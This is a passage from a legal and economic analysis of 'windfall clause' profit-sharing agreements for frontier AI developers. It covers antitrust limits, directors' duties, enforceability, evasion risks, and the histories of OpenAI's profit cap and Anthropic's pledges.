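But each refusal matters more when fewer firms dominate. There is a 20% chance that an agreement with a single dominant developer covers nobody, while there is almost no chance that four equal firms all refuse.

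A dominant firm also has less to lose by refusing to sign. Its customers and researchers have fewer places to go, so it gains less goodwill by signing. It has more money to fight a tax, so it has less need of the protection that signing offers. Both effects reduce the amount it would agree to pay, and it knows that the distributor has no other firm to turn to. Public hostility is the main factor that raises the amount. A firm that earned several percent of the world's income might face a much higher risk of a levy or a forced break-up than any of four smaller firms.

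The number of firms can also change during the talks. While several developers are close together, none can be confident of winning, and each might accept a promise that mostly binds the winner. Once one pulls ahead, the promise would cost it money but cost its rivals almost nothing. So the best time to negotiate is probably when there are few serious competitors but no clear winner. That resembles the present market, in which four firms have models near the top of the rankings.

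### Investors and rivals outside the agreement

A firm that signs alone may lose investors to rivals that keep all their profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues fear that the race to build advanced AI would then favour the firms least willing to share. If a signatory's value came almost entirely from its hoped-for windfall, its shares would sell for about 10% less than those of an identical rival that had not signed. At that discount, OpenAI would have to sell shares normally worth $50 billion to raise the $45 billion in cash it expects to use up this year. Granting shares at signing would shift most of this cost to the existing owners.

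Firms could protect themselves by signing an agreement that takes effect only when all their rivals have signed, which economists call an assurance contract. A firm that signs first owes nothing unless the others join. Each firm chooses between an agreement that binds everyone and no agreement at all, so it cannot stay out while its rivals are bound. Bova and colleagues assume a contract of this kind, so firms in their model do not try to benefit from their rivals' pledges without making their own.

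However, the condition gives every firm a veto. Anthropic reportedly stayed out of the 2026 talks about giving shares to the US government, and under an all-or-nothing contract one such refusal would release every other firm. The last firm to sign could also demand better terms, because the others need its signature. If the list of rivals included Chinese developers, the Chinese government might in effect have a veto too.

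A lower threshold would help. Suppose four firms have equal revenue and the agreement takes effect once firms with 75% of developers' revenue have signed. Any three firms could then bring it into force, so no single firm could block it by refusing. But each firm would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, because it would pay nothing and attract investors who want to avoid the charge. Governments could counter this by reserving some benefit, such as faster permits, for signatories.

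The contract would also need terms for new competitors. If it lapsed whenever an unsigned rival reached the frontier, a signatory could escape its obligations by quietly helping a start-up get there. But firms would worry about signing a contract that never lapsed, because it could bind them while a strong newcomer stayed free of it. A sensible compromise would be to reduce payments by a preset amount while a large rival remained outside the contract, and restore them when the rival joined or fell behind.

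### Antitrust limits on signing together

An agreement that depends on every rival signing is an agreement among competitors, so antitrust law applies to it. US courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

A promise to give money away need not harm competition, since each firm can still set its own prices and release whatever it likes. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading US companies belonged to an informal "5 percent club" whose members gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, has accepted that joint social responsibility efforts can add value without harming competition.

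The risk depends on the terms. Firms would need to keep their profit forecasts and product plans from one another, perhaps by reporting only to the distributor. They should also avoid paying each other's shareholders. Such payments would insure each firm against losing the race, but a firm that received part of a rival's profits would have less reason to compete with that rival.

A plaintiff could use the safety argument for signing against the firms. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a pledge is useful because it makes firms less eager to win, so they work more slowly and carefully. The plaintiff could describe this as an agreement to compete less.

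On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions brought a similar claim against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

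*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint". They cite a July 2026 statement signed by senior staff at several laboratories as evidence that the coordination began earlier. If a public exchange of views can lead to a lawsuit, a signed contract among the same firms probably could too.

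A windfall agreement would be easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow development, because subscribers lose nothing when a firm gives away part of its profits after earning them. But the defence would be weaker if the firms described the pledge in their documents as a way to slow development. Drafters who want both to share profits and to slow development might have to choose which aim to put in writing, and a court could still look at what the agreement does in practice.

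Good intentions would not save an agreement that did restrict competition. An antitrust expert answering a question about coordinated slowdowns in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that a 1978 Supreme Court decision, National Society of Professional Engineers, may prevent courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. In that case, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety, and lost. On this reasoning, firms could not excuse restricting competition by giving money to the poor.

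Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but this looks unlikely. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety, while Altman replied that the work need not wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broader one as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has questioned the sincerity of firms that ask for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

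Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption as well. One pointed to industries' long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many thought guidance from the agencies would help. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

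Firms planning a windfall agreement can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing, though it might make them less likely to win. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave developers more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. The two agencies are also revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new version could reasonably cover joint giving.

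Drafters could reduce the antitrust risk by having the distributor offer each developer the same contract, with no negotiation between developers. But a condition that all rivals must sign would still link the contracts. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors that had received the same proposal and knew that their rivals had too. The developers could therefore hardly deny that they had an agreement, though they would still have a good defence if the contract left them free to compete.

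A government could instead offer faster permits to any developer that signed. Each firm would then have its own reason to join, whatever its rivals did, so the contract would not need a condition about the other firms. Plaintiffs in a case like the one in California would also have much less evidence of a common plan. But each signatory would again face the risk that investors prefer a rival outside the agreement, so the permits would have to be valuable enough to outweigh that risk.

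## Making the agreement hold

A windfall agreement may have to last for decades before a large payment falls due. By then, the directors who signed it will probably have left, and their successors will have a strong reason to try to avoid paying. They could argue that the board had no power to sign, that the promise was never binding or that shareholders can stop the payment. They could also move the profits somewhere the agreement doesn't cover.

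### Whether directors may sign

Directors manage a company on behalf of its shareholders, so they cannot simply give its money away. Courts in Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state, apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, they accept a board's decision if the directors had no personal interest in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed that it served the company. The benefit to the company can be intangible, so a board can justify a gift by the goodwill it brings.

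Gifts must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a loose guide. In Kahn v. Sullivan (1991), a company had paid for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the courts let the gift stand without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

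Payments under the Clause could go well beyond 10% of income, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare the promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was lawful because the options were worth little when he received them.

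This argument weakens as a windfall approaches. In the previous section's estimates, the promise cost $0.65 billion for a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall 41 years away, and $340 billion for one with a 20% chance ten years away. A company with a taxable income of $20 billion can deduct gifts of up to $2 billion. The first promise fits within that limit, but the second is 170 times the limit. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were "imminent". The guide doesn't help a firm that is losing money, because such a firm has no taxable income.

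A board that signs now should therefore rely less on the promise's low cost and more on what the company gets in return. Its directors need to show roughly that C < G + R, the condition under which a firm would want to sign. They should record why they expected the goodwill and the lower risk of taxes or seizure to be worth more than the payments, preferably with an outside estimate. The rule protects an informed judgment even if it proves wrong. A director who receives a salary from the distributor should not vote, because a court might doubt that director's independence.

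Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Courts uphold an informed and disinterested decision as long as some person of sound judgment would approve it. So either board could sign the agreement even if it expected shareholders to lose somewhat overall, though it could not ignore their interests. But this status does not help the distributor collect. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they can also vote to convert the firm into an ordinary company.

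Other countries seem to be at least as permissive. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's review of the Clause, concludes that an English court would intervene only if no reasonable director could have thought signing served the company. Chinese company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities, although courts do not enforce this. O'Keefe and colleagues call their reading of Chinese law preliminary.

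### Whether the promise is binding

Courts do not usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, because contract law requires consideration. Each side must give or promise something in return. The things exchanged need not be equal in value, so the distributor could promise to run certain programmes or advise the firm on its other donations.

If the distributor gives nothing in return, American law offers a second way to enforce the promise, called promissory estoppel. A promise becomes binding if the firm should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement would prevent an injustice. For pledges to charity, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, drops the need to prove that anyone acted on the promise.

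California and New York still require proof that a charity has taken on work or debts because of the pledge. Without it, their courts generally refuse to enforce a promised gift. A distributor could meet this test by hiring staff or persuading other firms to sign.

However, a court using promissory estoppel may award only what the charity spent. In a 1902 California case, a railway company spent about $1,500 after being promised $2,000, and the court enforced the full $2,000. A less generous court could let a firm that owed $268 billion pay only the distributor's $5 million in set-up costs. It is much safer for the distributor to give the firm real consideration in return for its promise. In England, a firm can also make a binding promise by signing a deed, a formal document, but a distributor that had given nothing in return could not ask a court to order the firm to perform.

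Offering publicity is risky for the distributor in Britain. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if firms loudly advertise that they have signed, the competition regulator might treat this as coordination between rivals, which would void the agreement, though it describes this as unlikely. A firm with a huge bill might welcome that finding, because a single fine of at most 10% of its worldwide turnover could cost less than many years of payments.

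### Whether shareholders could stop payment

Before a firm makes its first large payment, a shareholder could ask a Delaware court for an injunction forbidding it. The shareholder would have to show that the payment is unlawful, that it would cause irreparable harm and that an injunction would be fair to everyone it affected. Losing a known sum of money is not normally irreparable, since damages can replace it. But O'Keefe and colleagues found a 1964 Delaware decision under which any threatened breach of directors' duties seems to count as irreparable harm.

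Fairness is therefore the distributor's main protection. In 2012, shareholders of El Paso, an energy company, asked a Delaware judge to change the terms of its merger with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought they would probably win their case and suffer irreparable harm, but still refused because the order would have forced Kinder Morgan into a bargain it had never made.

A distributor can count on this protection only if it is an innocent party. In the Revlon takeover case of the 1980s, a Delaware court suspended one bidder's contractual rights after concluding that the bidder and the board had used them to shut out a rival. A distributor that helped directors hide the likely cost of their promise would be in a similar position.

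The agreement also becomes harder to challenge over time, because shareholders generally have three years from the date the company signs to sue over a breach of directors' duties. In Kahn v. Seaboard (1993), shareholders had sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986. The court rejected their argument that each payment was a new wrong, holding that payments under a standing contract are "legal obligations, not wrongs". A firm should therefore sign at least three years before it expects a windfall, and publish the terms so that nobody can claim it concealed them.

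### Ways to avoid paying

The simplest way for a signatory to avoid sharing its profit is to let another company in the same group earn it. Binding the parent company and counting its subsidiaries' profits worldwide would prevent this. The owners might also create a new parent above the signatory, so the contract should require any new parent to sign before it takes control.

A firm could also pay its cash to shareholders before the distributor collects. It would still owe the same amount, since the Clause measures profit before dividends, but it might not have enough left to pay. Delaware companies may normally pay dividends only from the surplus left after subtracting their debts, which would include any payment due under the Clause. An exception lets a company with no surplus pay dividends out of recent profits. The contract should close this gap by requiring the firm to pay the distributor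 first. Quarterly instalments would stop the firm from emptying its accounts before the year's bill arrived.

Extra spending reduces profit but rarely helps the owners. In the 20% bracket, wasting a dollar saves the firm only 20 cents. The distributor should worry instead about money that reaches the owners by another route, such as enormous pay for a founder or inflated prices for supplies from a company the founder owns. The contract can add these sums back to profit, fix the accounting rules at signing and let the distributor's auditors inspect the books.

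It is much harder to stop a firm from selling the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale at a fair price would gain the firm nothing, because the proceeds would count as profit. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by the same law student, describes how a firm could still avoid paying. Suppose a majority shareholder privately believes that a division will soon earn a windfall, while outsiders value it at $100 billion. The firm sells the division to a company that hasn't signed, takes $100 billion of the buyer's new shares as payment and passes them to its own shareholders. If the firm has no other profits that year, its profit is below the first threshold of $128 billion and it owes nothing.

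This trick works only with a small buyer. In the 2060 example, the Clause takes about 10% of a windfall. If the buyer was already worth $100 billion, shareholders would own only half of the combined company, so they would give up half the windfall to avoid losing a tenth of it. They gain only if they own more than 90% of the combined company, which means the buyer's existing business must be worth less than about $11 billion. But the smaller the buyer, the more it looks like a shell, and English courts already disregard sham companies that a seller has set up to escape a contract.

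The contract should forbid a firm from selling or exclusively licensing its AI unless the recipient also signs the contract. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests a day's notice before the firm trades intellectual property for shares, to give the distributor a chance to seek an injunction, but a month would be more realistic. Without notice, the distributor might learn of the sale too late to stop it, and an English court would not take the AI away from a buyer who had acted in good faith.

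A public register would make it hard for a buyer to claim not to have known about the agreement. American lenders can register a security interest in a borrower's software and patents, and that interest generally survives a sale. A distributor with the same right could enforce its claim against the AI even after the firm sold it, though the firm's lenders would object if the distributor's claim ranked ahead of theirs.

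A company is still bound by its contracts after it moves its legal home abroad, but courts in the new country may not enforce them. Drafters can require the firm to keep accepting the original court's authority, and ask its subsidiaries in several countries to guarantee the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues caution that a subsidiary's guarantee of its parent's debts is harder to enforce than a parent's guarantee of its subsidiary's debts.

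No list of prohibitions will cover every way to evade the agreement. American law adds a duty of good faith to every contract, and a court could apply that duty to schemes that nobody foresaw. English courts rarely add such a duty and have read even written good-faith clauses narrowly. An agreement under English law therefore needs more explicit prohibitions, and an opening statement of its purpose to guide the judge.

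### What a court would award

Once a firm's accounts show a windfall, the windfall function sets the sum owed and a court can order the firm to pay it. A breach before the windfall is harder to remedy. If the firm sells its AI early, the distributor has lost only a chance of future payments, and English courts award nothing for losses they consider "remote speculation". *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that judges might dismiss a forecast of profits above 1% of world output until the profits arrived. The distributor would also need the firm's own technical records to prove its case.

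The parties could agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike out that clause as a penalty, since it could lead to billions in damages for profits that never come. They could instead let a panel of experts value the loss, but the firm would want sceptics on the panel and would still know more than the panel about its own prospects.

A promise of shares is easier to enforce. Courts tend to award damages when money is an adequate substitute for what the claimant lost, but English courts will order a company to hand over shares that the claimant could not buy elsewhere. The distributor could therefore ask for a special class of shares. An English company would normally need 75% of its shareholders' votes to create one, so the company should hold the vote before it signs the agreement.

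Even when the debt is clear, a firm may find it cheaper to fight than to pay. Suppose it owes $268 billion, a lawsuit takes five years and the firm earns 10% a year on the money in the meantime. If the distributor has a 70% chance of winning, refusing to pay costs the firm, in today's money,

0.7 × $268 billion / 1.1⁵ = $116 billion.

The table also shows the cost if the contract charges 10% interest on late payments.

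| Distributor's chance of winning | Expected cost of refusing, without interest | Expected cost of refusing, with 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $83 billion | $134 billion |
| 70% | $116 billion | $188 billion |
| 90% | $150 billion | $241 billion |

Interest eliminates the firm's gain from delay, but not its gain from the chance that the distributor loses. Drafters can reduce that chance by making the terms simple and the evidence easy to get. Making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees would help the distributor bring the case, but even $5 billion of fees would barely affect the firm's decision. The table leaves out the harm to the firm's reputation, which could be large.

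### A signatory richer than its enforcers

These figures assume that the courts are independent and that the firm would obey them. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP would earn $2.56 trillion a year, more than almost any government collects in revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract can fully stop such a firm from corrupting or intimidating the people who enforce it. They suggest, among other things, giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. But the firm would run that AI and could weaken it or read the distributor's questions. The distributor would be safer with enough money to pay for a rival's AI.

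Shares protect the distributor better, provided it receives them before the firm becomes so powerful. The firm would then have to take away property rather than just withhold a payment. If the shares are publicly traded, the distributor can also sell them to raise money without the firm's cooperation. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed companies to give shareholders a contractual veto over specified actions, so the stake could come with a right to block a sale of the AI. But a firm that could defy the courts could also ignore a shareholder's rights.

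Escrow places assets with a neutral third party, which releases them when a stated event occurs. Cash escrow would not work before a windfall, because securing one year's payment would take $268 billion that the firm did not yet have. Shares are more practical, since the firm can issue them when it signs. If it later missed a payment, the escrow agent would give the distributor enough shares to cover the debt. Releasing many more than that might count as a penalty. After the windfall, cash escrow becomes useful in disputes. The agreement could require the firm to deposit the disputed sum within 30 days and argue afterwards, so that it would gain nothing by dragging out the case.

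The small early payments would serve partly as a warning. If a firm stops paying $2 billion a year, the distributor learns of the firm's intentions while the courts can probably still control it. The payments also strengthen the legal claim. In an example from the Restatement, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and his estate owes the rest. But a firm may make small payments for years because they are a cheap way to buy goodwill, and still refuse to make the first large one.

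The best court would have power over the firm's assets but be beyond its influence. Courts in the firm's home country usually have that power, but the firm also has the most political influence there. Arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, partly solves this problem. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. No treaty of similar reach covers ordinary court judgments.

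An award can still go unpaid for years. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia fought the award for over a decade without paying. A company would be easier to pursue, because it lacks the legal immunity that protects much of a state's property. If an AI firm had customers in 100 countries, the distributor could ask courts in those countries to seize the firm's bank accounts, data centres and the money customers owed it.

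Arbitrators generally cannot bind a buyer who never agreed to arbitrate, so the contract should also let the distributor ask ordinary courts for urgent injunctions. Courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, and a developer's home government could outlaw payment to protect the company. The distributor would then depend on seizing assets abroad, without the powers tax authorities have to compel payment.

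### Changing the terms later

A court enforces a contract as it stands, but the parties can normally change it whenever both agree. OpenAI's profit cap ended through a change of terms. A powerful signatory might therefore never need to win a lawsuit. In the example above, a claim with a 70% chance of success is worth $116 billion today if no interest accrues. The distributor's trustees could sensibly accept an immediate offer of $130 billion, less than half of what the firm owes. With 10% interest, they would have reason to hold out for $188 billion.

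The people who are supposed to benefit may have no say in such a deal. Under American law, two parties can usually change a promise that benefits someone else until that person relies on it, accepts it or sues, unless the contract forbids changes. Drafters could require an independent body to approve any reduction, and let an outside plaintiff challenge it. Requiring that any concession go to every signatory would be more effective than asking the other signatories for their consent, which would achieve little if they hoped for the same reduction. With four equal firms, forgiving one firm $10 billion would then cost the distributor $40 billion, so it would be much less willing to give way.

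Some changes to the agreement would be reasonable, particularly if governments began to tax the same profits for the same purpose. In Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe suggested that the distributor could then release signatories or reduce what they owe. Deciding which taxes qualify is difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace the Clause, but a poorly designed national one should not. They doubt this distinction could be written into the contract in advance, so they would let a signatory put its case to an independent international panel. The panel could also give partial credit, for example by cutting a payment of $268 billion to $168 billion if a new tax sent $100 billion to the people the Clause was meant to help.

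Bova and colleagues stress that firms must find one another's commitments credible, and they would not if the agreement were easy to loosen. The parties should therefore settle who may approve a change, and on what grounds, before anyone knows which firm will want one.

Corporate law also makes it easier to lower the payments than to raise them. A board that agrees to pay more is making a new promise, and a court would judge its cost by the firm's prospects at that time, when a windfall might be close. Shareholders would have another three years to challenge it. A board that negotiates a reduction gives them little reason to sue. Drafters who accept low payments at the start, hoping to raise them later, will probably be unable to do so.

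## What became of earlier promises by AI developers

No frontier developer has publicly signed a windfall agreement, but OpenAI's cap on investors' profits came close to one. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, before it had produced any money for the nonprofit that was to receive the profits above it.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary called OpenAI LP. Under terms OpenAI (2019) announced that March, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. Each investor negotiated a cap in advance,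 and the company expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft, which became its largest outside investor, did not take part in the first round and was to have a different cap, according to Fortune (2019).

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts, only directors with no financial stake could vote. But OpenAI wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and the people the arrangement was meant to benefit had no contract they could use to prevent changes to it.

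OpenAI seems to have loosened its profit cap before abandoning it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. An investor who had put in $10 million could by then receive about $6.2 billion before the nonprofit got anything.

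### The 2025 recapitalisation

In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case meant all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the charity (The Markup, *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, 2025). Opponents of the plan petitioned Bonta to step in, and OpenAI (2025) responded with a letter saying that it was meeting its legal obligations.

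In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would keep control. It also needed a deal with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly entitled to about 49% of the profits. The Decoder reports that the two companies reached a provisional agreement that September.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, abolishing the cap on returns and giving all its owners ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also received a warrant, a type of option on more shares, which pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The chair of OpenAI's board announced that the Foundation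 would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI risks, but gave no timetable (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

Jennings and Bonta attached conditions before agreeing not to object. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a new mission for the company. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

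These conditions protect the Foundation's control better than its money. They don't require the Foundation to spend a set amount or keep its 26% stake. Bonta did rely on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was financially fair to the nonprofit, and Jennings hired a financial adviser to examine it. The California agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the special shares that give the Foundation control.

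Bonta was negotiating on behalf of his state as well as humanity. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its mission and its directors' duties, and the agreement mentions the expected jobs and tax revenue. An enforcer with a local interest might be less strict with a company that could leave.

Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit has never been seen to impose its values on the business. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. If the company wanted to buy back the Foundation's shares cheaply, nearly the same people would negotiate for both sides. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened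 to leave.

### Musk's lawsuit

The nonprofit's directors could have refused the new terms, but they approved them unanimously. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, sued the company and Altman in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission.

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding on 18 May (OPB's *Jury sides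 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

The case shows the risk to a distributor of waiting to object. A three-year limit prevents shareholders from challenging a windfall agreement late, but a similar limit can also prevent people who wait too long from holding a firm to its promises. A distributor that tolerates small changes to keep good relations might later be unable to challenge them.

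### What the nonprofit gave up

Whether the exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI negotiated its caps investor by investor, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose investors and staff had put in $20 billion under caps that averaged 20 times. They could have taken out $400 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the rest. Suppose also that a buyer pays V for the whole company, and that the Foundation still owns 26%. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit would receive

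- under the old caps, V − $400 billion, or nothing if V is below $400 billion;
- under the present shareholding, 0.26 × V.

The third column of the table assumes that the caps rose by 20% a year for 15 years before the sale, which would lift the investors' limit to about $6.2 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under original caps | Under caps that rose for 15 years | Under the 26% shareholding |
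|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $0 | $78 billion |
| $852 billion | $452 billion | $0 | $222 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under its shareholding than under the original profit caps if OpenAI is worth less than about $540 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so an immediate sale would have brought the nonprofit $130 billion under the new terms and $100 billion under the old ones. But the nonprofit lost most of its claim on a windfall. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $7 trillion less than under the old terms.

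Even a small chance of the windfall would have made the old caps worth more on average than the shares. If OpenAI could end up worth either $300 billion or $10 trillion, the original caps would be worth more whenever the chance of the larger outcome was above about 1.1%. With the caps that rose for 15 years, the chance would have to be above about 6%.

The warrant narrows the gap only slightly. If the number of shares stays the same, a tenfold rise in the share price would raise the company's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion. At $10 trillion, the Foundation would gain about $50 billion for each 1% of the company that the warrant covered. Even if it covered 10%, the Foundation would recover only $500 billion of the lost $7 trillion.

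OpenAI's best defence for removing its original profit caps is that investors would not have given a capped company enough money to become so valuable. To make up for the Foundation's smaller share, removing the caps would have to make a $10 trillion outcome about 3.7 times as likely. That is a large increase, but a possible one for a company that depends on outside money. The Foundation can also sell shares to pay for grants now, whereas under the caps it would have had to wait until investors had received their full return.

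### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 without any cap on what shareholders can earn. Its best-known safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no right to dividends or any other money (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Anthropic says it made the trust a stockholder because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. The trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, could appoint directors who favour generous giving, but the trust itself has no money to distribute.

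The trust's power also has limits. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share that also carries no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The company's financial promises are separate from the trust, and some of them come from individuals. The table shows their value at the offer price of $83 a share, based on figures from the filing and press estimates collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

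| Promise | Who made it | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | $70 billion | Anthropic has issued the shares but owns the fund |
| Match for staff donations | Anthropic | $46 billion | Depends on what staff donate |
| Staff donations | About half of employees, personally | $20 billion | Most cannot give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
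| 80% of founders' shares | Seven founders, personally | $112 billion | Each founder can withdraw |

The founders' pledge is the largest of these promises and the weakest. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. Unless a named charity has relied on a pledge, nobody would have much of a case if a founder changed his or her mind, and the company would owe nothing. The founders can also give without losing power. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder can give away 98% of his or her stock and still help decide how to cast the controlling vote.

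Employees have a stronger reason to follow through, because Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate and one for each that newer staff donate. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities. They can't take the shares back, but the law sets no deadline for passing the money on. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities are not counting on an immediate windfall.

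The Public Benefit Fund is the closest of these promises to a windfall agreement. Anthropic gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, the same share that Altman reportedly offered the US government. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline (Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026)). These additions work much like the brackets of the windfall function, except that the board can decline to make them. Assuming that the baseline is the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering and that each step is a 50% rise on the one before, the fund would have 13% of a $10 trillion company ($1.3 trillion) if the board made every addition, and 5% ($500 billion) if it made none.

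The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. But Anthropic has not transferred the shares to anyone independent or announced when the fund will start distributing money. An attorney general would probably have much less power over the fund than over the OpenAI Foundation, and an outsider would have difficulty stopping a future board from taking the shares back. Anthropic could fix this by transferring the shares to an independent trust or charity, and it has said it will publish more about the fund's governance.

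### Google's 1%

Google made a similar promise when it went public in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to investors that they intended to give a new foundation "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form", along with employees' time. Google gave the foundation $90 million in 2005 but ran much of its philanthropy through Google.org, a division of the company that could also invest in businesses.

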